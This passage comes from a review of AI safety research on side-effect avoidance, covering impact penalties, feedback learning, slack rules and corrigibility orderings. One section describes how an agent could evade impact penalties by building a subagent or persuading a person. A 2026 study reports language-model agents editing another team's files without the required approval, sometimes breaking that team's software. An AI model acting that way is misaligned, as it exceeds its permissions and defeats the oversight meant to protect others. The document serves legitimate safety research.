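| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of the unpenalised agent's |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About equal |

Turner and colleagues tuned the method's settings on the first of four tasks and reused them on the other three, so the results on those three are better evidence than results from a weight tuned separately for each world. A crude penalty on any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than their method on two of the tasks, but it consistently earned less reward, and usually none where new cells appeared at random.

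The size of the benefit varied. In a separate set of runs on the easy task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects, rather than 28%. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, and the authors could not explain why. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving.

### When doing nothing is a bad comparison

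Like Amodei and colleagues, Lindner and colleagues object that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent driving a car on a highway does nothing, it will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed a similar problem on a winding road, where the do-nothing baseline is always a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but somebody would have to write one for each kind of task.

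Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that a baseline needn't be safe. It should represent what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalised for outcomes it didn't cause. This works in the sushi restaurant example, where the agent is a bystander, but is less convincing in the highway example, where the default outcome results from the agent's failure to steer.

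The same paper shows that offsetting is sometimes desirable. In its example, an agent leaves a house to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the agent leaves the door open. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The ordinary inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, because the vase would be whole if the agent had stayed at home. But that baseline also makes an agent put a rescued vase back on the belt.

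Krakovna and colleagues chose the ordinary inaction baseline for their new method. They reason that side effects matter because people may want other tasks done later in the same place. The agent therefore receives a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks, each defined as reaching some state. To prevent interference, they imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far. If the real agent needs n steps to reach a state and the idle one needs n′, the bonus for that state is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. The agent earns no bonus for keeping the sushi from the diner, because the idle agent could never reach a state with uneaten sushi.

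In a world without chance, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. It adds a justification, and a proof that in such worlds no policy can earn a larger bonus than the baseline policy, so the agent has no incentive to interfere.

The exact version avoided all interference and side effects in the four gridworlds where it could run. It ran out of memory on a fifth, a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation averaged about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent without the bonus.

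To stop the agent from putting the vase back, Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding every state in which the vase is safe, not just rescuing it. Lindner and colleagues give three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also outweigh the penalty for new side effects after the task is done. Some tasks, such as running a factory, have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off. They propose identifying which effects follow from the goal and protecting only those, but they leave open how to do this for tasks without a clear goal state.

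They also worry about chaotic worlds, where any ordinary movement changes a great deal. A penalty weak enough to let the agent move there would also allow real harm. SafeLife is a partial answer, since its patterns are chaotic and the agent still completed its tasks.

### Toxic waste and the choice of weight

Measuring how much an agent changes its environment doesn't show whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It will prefer a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to an equally productive one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste. No penalty size fixes this, because a large penalty makes the agent shut down the plant and a small one still permits the toxic reaction. The agent would also have no reason to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so without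 any drawback.

Both methods might be adjusted to address this criticism. Turner and colleagues suggest using auxiliary goals related to the job, so that an agent that had learned to handle vases and clean floors would be penalised for anything that made those tasks harder. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback. Lindner and colleagues object that somebody would then have to specify what matters, which the penalty was meant to avoid.

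Choosing the overall weight is difficult too. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. Naiff and Goel add that the designers might not notice, because some harm appears only later. For the future-tasks method, Krakovna and colleagues used the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task. Unlike their earlier procedure, this one needs no hidden score, but it can't guarantee that the highest workable weight is high enough. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) shows that a system inspired by attainable utility preservation can adjust the weight as it runs, in response to observed harm.

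### Getting round the penalty with a subagent

In *Subagents and impact measures*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objects that attainable utility preservation measures what one agent could achieve, so that agent might build another and have it do the work.

In one of his examples, a robot would be penalised for getting closer to a device that lets it teleport. It builds a second robot nearby without ever changing its own prospects of achieving the auxiliary goal. It then stands still, which incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline because standing still is also the baseline action. The second robot, which has no penalty, heads for the teleporter. If its activities would affect the first robot's prospects, it can be programmed to help or hinder the first robot just enough to cancel the effect.

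Naiff and Goel explain that an agent can get around penalties for gaining abilities by building a subagent, but not penalties for losing them. The agent must also give up control of the subagent, because otherwise the subagent's abilities count as its own. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so it is less vulnerable to this. However, it doesn't restrain an agent from gaining power, and they argue that a powerful enough agent could do drastic things while keeping every state within reach. They add that the agent needn't build anything if it can persuade a person to act for it.

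None of the agents in these experiments could build anything or persuade anyone, so the objection concerns much more capable systems. The objection is more damaging to attainable utility preservation, which penalises gains partly to keep agents from accumulating power. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents the method as a way to reduce an agent's impact and writes that he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

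## Where the approaches disagree and what the evidence shows

The approaches ask designers for different things.

| Requirement | Learning from feedback (Saisubramanian) | Relative reachability (Krakovna) | Attainable utility preservation (Turner) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of harms | None at the start, but people must supply it later | No list of harms | No list of harms, and the auxiliary rewards can be random |
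| Model of the environment | Yes, for planning | Yes, to simulate doing nothing | Only to catch delayed effects |
| A do-nothing action | No | Yes, except with the starting-state baseline | Yes |
| State features | Whatever predicts the harm, such as the floor surface | The damage itself, such as dirt on the rug | The damage itself |
| Human time | Up to 7,000 answers in the tests, or constant supervision for corrections | None for learning about harm | None for learning about harm |
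| Number to set | Slack, in the task's own units | Weight β | Weight λ |

In Saisubramanian and colleagues' box-pushing world, the state includes the robot's position, whether it is pushing the box and what surface it is on, but not whether the rug is dirty. The agent can still learn from feedback, because it can connect a person's objection with pushing the box over a rug. They note in their survey that an agent with outside feedback may only need to observe the conditions that trigger a side effect.

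Relative reachability would detect no damage in this world. After crossing the rug, the robot can still reach every state it could reach before, because the model has no separate states for a clean rug and a dirty one. To make the damage detectable, a designer would have to add dirt to the model, which is unlikely if they hadn't thought of it.

Lindner and colleagues argue that the better an agent predicts the detailed consequences of its actions, the more change it will find in anything it does, and so the stronger its incentive to do nothing.

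### Who has to know what counts as harm?

Saisubramanian and colleagues write that earlier methods, including impact measures, assume the agent already knows something about what causes side effects and when they occur. Turner and colleagues write that their agents avoid side effects "without specification of what counts as a side effect".

Judging by the inputs, Turner and colleagues are closer to the truth, because neither relative reachability nor attainable utility preservation needs an input that identifies a vase as valuable. Relative reachability needs the set of states, the agent's experience of moving between them, a do-nothing action and a weight. Attainable utility preservation uses auxiliary rewards in place of the set of states.

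Knowledge of harm still gets in by other routes, including the choice of state features and the choice of weight. Krakovna and colleagues picked their weight using a score, hidden from the agent, that counted the side effect. Turner and colleagues likewise judged each setting using a hidden score that deducted 2 points for the side effect.

Lindner and colleagues add that attainable utility preservation still needs someone to specify which tasks the agent might do in future. This objection is weaker in the gridworlds, where random rewards were enough.

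Saisubramanian and colleagues also write that these methods target avoidable side effects, but their survey lists relative reachability as applying whether or not a side effect is avoidable. The survey seems right, since an agent that has to break one vase still gets a larger penalty for breaking two.

Their complaint that impact measures may penalise good side effects holds up better. Suppose a robot removes an old stain on its way across a room and can't put it back. Relative reachability penalises the cleaning because the robot can no longer return the room to its stained state. If the robot instead unlocks a door that it could lock again, undiscounted relative reachability adds no penalty, but attainable utility preservation may add one because goals behind the door have become easier to achieve. Neither formula accounts for whether people like the result.

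Saisubramanian's method relies on feedback, which someone has to provide. Turner and colleagues object that negative feedback arrives after each mistake and leaves the agent to work out which of its actions was responsible. Identifying the action isn't a problem for the harms Saisubramanian's method covers, because they follow immediately from a single action. An agent can also get some kinds of feedback before making a mistake, by asking for approval before it acts, but a person still has to foresee the harm in order to reject the action.

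Krakovna and colleagues have a different doubt, about whether human oversight can teach an agent a general habit of avoiding side effects. They expect this to depend on the range of settings in which people oversee the agent and on how well it generalises from them, both of which are hard to quantify.

The feedback experiments don't settle this. The box-pushing agent applied what it learned about one patch of rug to other patches, but Saisubramanian and colleagues did not test it in a different setting, such as a house full of vases. They were trying to fix one agent's behaviour in one task, so the doubt is about something their method doesn't attempt.

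Krakovna and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with a general penalty reducing the amount of human input the agent needs, but they did not test this. A car might then avoid irreversible damage, such as knocking down a wall, from its first day, and learn from complaints not to splash people.

### Three extra steps or a dirty rug

In the earlier example, the robot's direct route over the rug takes 10 steps and its detour takes 13. The comparison here ignores discounting, and therefore also the limit on each decision that made the published slack rule forbid this detour. An agent that minimizes steps plus weighted harm takes the detour when the weight times the harm is more than 3. A lexicographic agent takes it when the slack is at least 3, however large or small the harm. An agent with an impact budget, as Amodei and colleagues suggested, takes it when the harm of crossing the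 rug exceeds the budget.

This table shows what each agent does as the harm varies, treating harm and impact as the same number.

| Harm of crossing | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 | Slack 2 | Slack 3 | Impact budget 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses | Detours | Crosses |
| 10 | Crosses | Detours | Crosses | Detours | Detours |
| 1,000 | Detours | Detours | Crosses | Detours | Detours |

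The slack rule goes wrong in two cells. With a slack of 2, the agent does 1,000 units of harm because avoiding it would take one step more than the slack allows. With a slack of 3, it walks three extra steps to avoid 1 unit of harm, which many people would think a waste. The size of the harm affects the agent's choice only among routes that are within the slack.

A weight of 1 gives sensible answers in all three rows, but only if the harm figures are right. If the agent estimates a harm of 1,000 as 2, it crosses the rug. If it estimates a harmless change as 1,000, it will walk up to 999 extra steps to avoid that change. With a weight of 0.1, the agent accepts a harm of 10 to save three steps, so the designer also has to know how many steps a unit of harm is worth.

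Impact measures make this harder because they measure change rather than harm, as in the toxic-waste example, and no choice of weight can correct that.

Saisubramanian and colleagues object that earlier methods offer no principled way to balance harm against the task and no guarantee of task performance. In their example, a detour takes ten times as long as the direct route, and the user may prefer some dirt on the rug. A weight does strike a balance, and it limits how much task reward the agent gives up. If the agent optimises the weighted sum exactly, that loss is never more than the weight times the harm avoided. But designers can't calculate this limit for a harm they haven't foreseen, whereas they can state a slack of three steps in advance.

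A slack can also select routes that no weight would. Suppose the robot could cut across a corner of the rug in 12 steps, with a harm of 6, while crossing the whole rug takes 10 steps with a harm of 10. The detour still takes 13 steps and does no harm. The agent needs a weight above 1/2 to prefer the corner to the full crossing, and a weight below 1/6 to prefer it to the detour. No weight satisfies both, but an agent with a slack of 2 takes the corner. This difference matters only if the robot must commit to one route. By choosing at random between the full crossing and the detour, it could average 12 steps with an average harm of about 3.3.

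Krakovna and colleagues chose a weighted penalty because they thought hard constraints were too inflexible. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't break eggs to make an omelette, however great the reward. An agent with an impact budget can't either if breaking the eggs would exceed the budget. Saisubramanian's slack avoids this problem because it limits how much task performance the agent can give up, but doesn't limit the agent's impact. The agent will therefore break eggs, or do severe harm, whenever the task requires it.

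### The modified relative reachability test

Saisubramanian and colleagues report the only direct comparison of the two approaches. They ran a version of relative reachability alongside their own lexicographic agents in their box-pushing and driving worlds.

Saisubramanian and her coauthors write that they couldn't feasibly compare their approach directly with relative reachability, because it makes assumptions that don't hold in their setting, so they modified it. The modified agent still subtracted a weighted penalty from its task reward, but the penalty came from a model of harm learned from simulated human answers to random queries. The lexicographic agent used the same kind of feedback. The test therefore compares two ways of combining harm with the task, a weighted sum and a ranking with slack. It doesn't show whether counting unreachable states would have detected the harm.

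They tried weights between 0.1 and 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training. The weighted agent did poorly with the learned model, no matter how many queries it had. It did much better with a perfect model of harm, sometimes performing about as well as an agent that knew exactly which actions to avoid.

One possible reason is that a weighted sum depends on accurate estimates of how large each harm is. If the model predicts a harm of 2 when the true harm is 10, an agent with a weight of 1 crosses the rug to save three steps. A lexicographic agent with enough slack still avoids the rug, as long as the model ranks crossing it as worse than the detour. But this is at best part of the explanation. The learning problem was easy, and thousands of queries should have produced a nearly perfect model, so it is puzzling that a perfect one made such a difference.

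The range of weights tested also favoured the lexicographic agent. Saisubramanian and colleagues kept the weight below 1 because their setting puts the task first, whereas Krakovna and colleagues had tried weights up to 300. A weight above 1 might have worked with the learned model. The result is therefore weak evidence that slack works better than weights, and it is no evidence against relative reachability as Krakovna defined it.

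### Splashed pedestrians and broken machines

The two groups also focus on different harms. Saisubramanian and colleagues agree that discussing catastrophic side effects is essential, but say designers generally test for such failures before deployment. Milder side effects happen more often, and developers tend to overlook them when the only remedy is to withdraw the product. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house.

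Turner and colleagues worry more about harm that nobody can undo afterwards, such as broken machines and injured workers.

Each method handles the other's main example poorly. Undiscounted relative reachability would count little or no loss when an agent splashes a pedestrian, because the pedestrian dries off, while a few complaints would teach Saisubramanian's agent to slow down. But if her agent breaks a machine beyond repair, a complaint comes too late to prevent the loss.

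The survey includes a case that fits neither category well. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that this problem emerged only after people in Asia began using the product. This suggests that testing before deployment can miss serious harms as well as mild ones, which weakens their reason for focusing on mild ones.

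The division isn't complete, however. The survey classes Saisubramanian's own method as one for irreversible side effects, and describes the methods it covers, including impact measures, as generally targeting harms that are significant but not safety-critical.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, reverses Saisubramanian's order. A corrigible agent is one that accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi's agent has five objectives, in this order:

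1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Keep its impact low.
5. Do its task.

The fourth objective extends attainable utility preservation to agents that are unsure what state the world is in. The agent compares how well it expects each auxiliary goal to be met under its current beliefs with how well it expects that goal to be met after it acts.

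Nayebi enforces the order with weights. For the proof to hold, the smallest possible breach of the low-impact objective must outweigh the largest possible difference in task reward. If the task reward ranges from −1 to 1 and the smallest breach is 0.1, for example, the weight on impact must be more than 20 times the weight on the task. A weighted sum with weights this far apart works like a strict ranking with no slack. If crossing the rug counted as such a breach, the robot would take a detour of any length to avoid it.

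This ranking gives severe harms priority, which Saisubramanian's order does not, but it seems to bring back the omelette problem. If every way of doing the task has some measurable impact, the agent has reason to propose doing nothing. The ranking also depends on the impact measure being right, and it would protect the old stain as strongly as the expensive machine.

Nayebi proves limits on how often an agent would break the safety objectives if it learned them with small errors, but reports no experiments. Nayebi acknowledges that measuring impact for agents that use tools and work for hours will need richer data, and that the method doesn't yet extend to robots with continuous actions.

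### Penalties and feedback for language-model agents

A more recent experiment compares a penalty for harm with feedback about it, using language models instead of gridworld agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) put two agents in a shared code repository. Each had its own task and files, and a reviewer was supposed to approve any change one agent needed in the other's files. When the reviewer became unavailable, agents often made the changes for each other without approval. The researchers call such a change a favour.

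Some favours broke software belonging to a team that wasn't present. The researchers built the tasks so that the obvious change did this damage, while a more careful change would have helped without harming anyone. In the penalty condition, both agents lost 10 points for each of the absent team's tests that failed, the same amount an agent earned for passing one of its own tests. In the two feedback conditions, agents lost no points but saw a report of the failures before their next task. The more detailed report identified the exact change that caused them.

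Each condition had 20 runs of 10 tasks. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Condition | Favours in 200 tasks | Harmful favours | Safe favours | Share harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 87 | 43.9% |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 | 24.1% |
| Basic feedback | 165 | 42 | 123 | 25.5% |
| Detailed feedback | 174 | 36 | 138 | 20.7% |

Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the penalty made help safer partly by making agents help less. The counts support this, but safe favours also rose from 87 to 107, so most of the improvement came from agents finding better ways to help. In one task without the penalty, the agent that owned the file raised a limit for every service. In the matching run with the penalty, the owner added a separate setting for the one service that needed it. In another task, an agent under the penalty endorsed a harmless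 change but didn't make it.

Detailed feedback produced the most instances of safe help. Agents under the penalty did slightly fewer harmful favours in total, 34 against 36, because they helped less often. Which approach did better depends on how much the help is worth, and a difference of two cases is too small to be strong evidence.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the penalty's effect, because agents in the penalty condition also saw a running record of the points they had lost. All four rows are for one model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. In the study's main runs, at most 1.4% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's favours on such tasks did harm, so a penalty or feedback would have almost no harm to reduce.

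The study draws on Saisubramanian's papers, which Zilberstein also co-wrote. It cites the 2020 paper on learning from feedback when it mentions unforeseen harm, and takes the idea of a penalty from the 2024 paper on coordinating several robots. It cites neither Krakovna nor Turner, and its penalty is not an impact measure, because the agents lost points for failing tests the researchers had written in advance. A harmful change that no test covered would not have been penalized.

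Choudhury and colleagues also tested a blanket rule on a mix of harmful and harmless tasks, telling agents to make only the changes that their own task required. This completely stopped the favours and the harm they caused, but the agents that needed help failed all their tasks.
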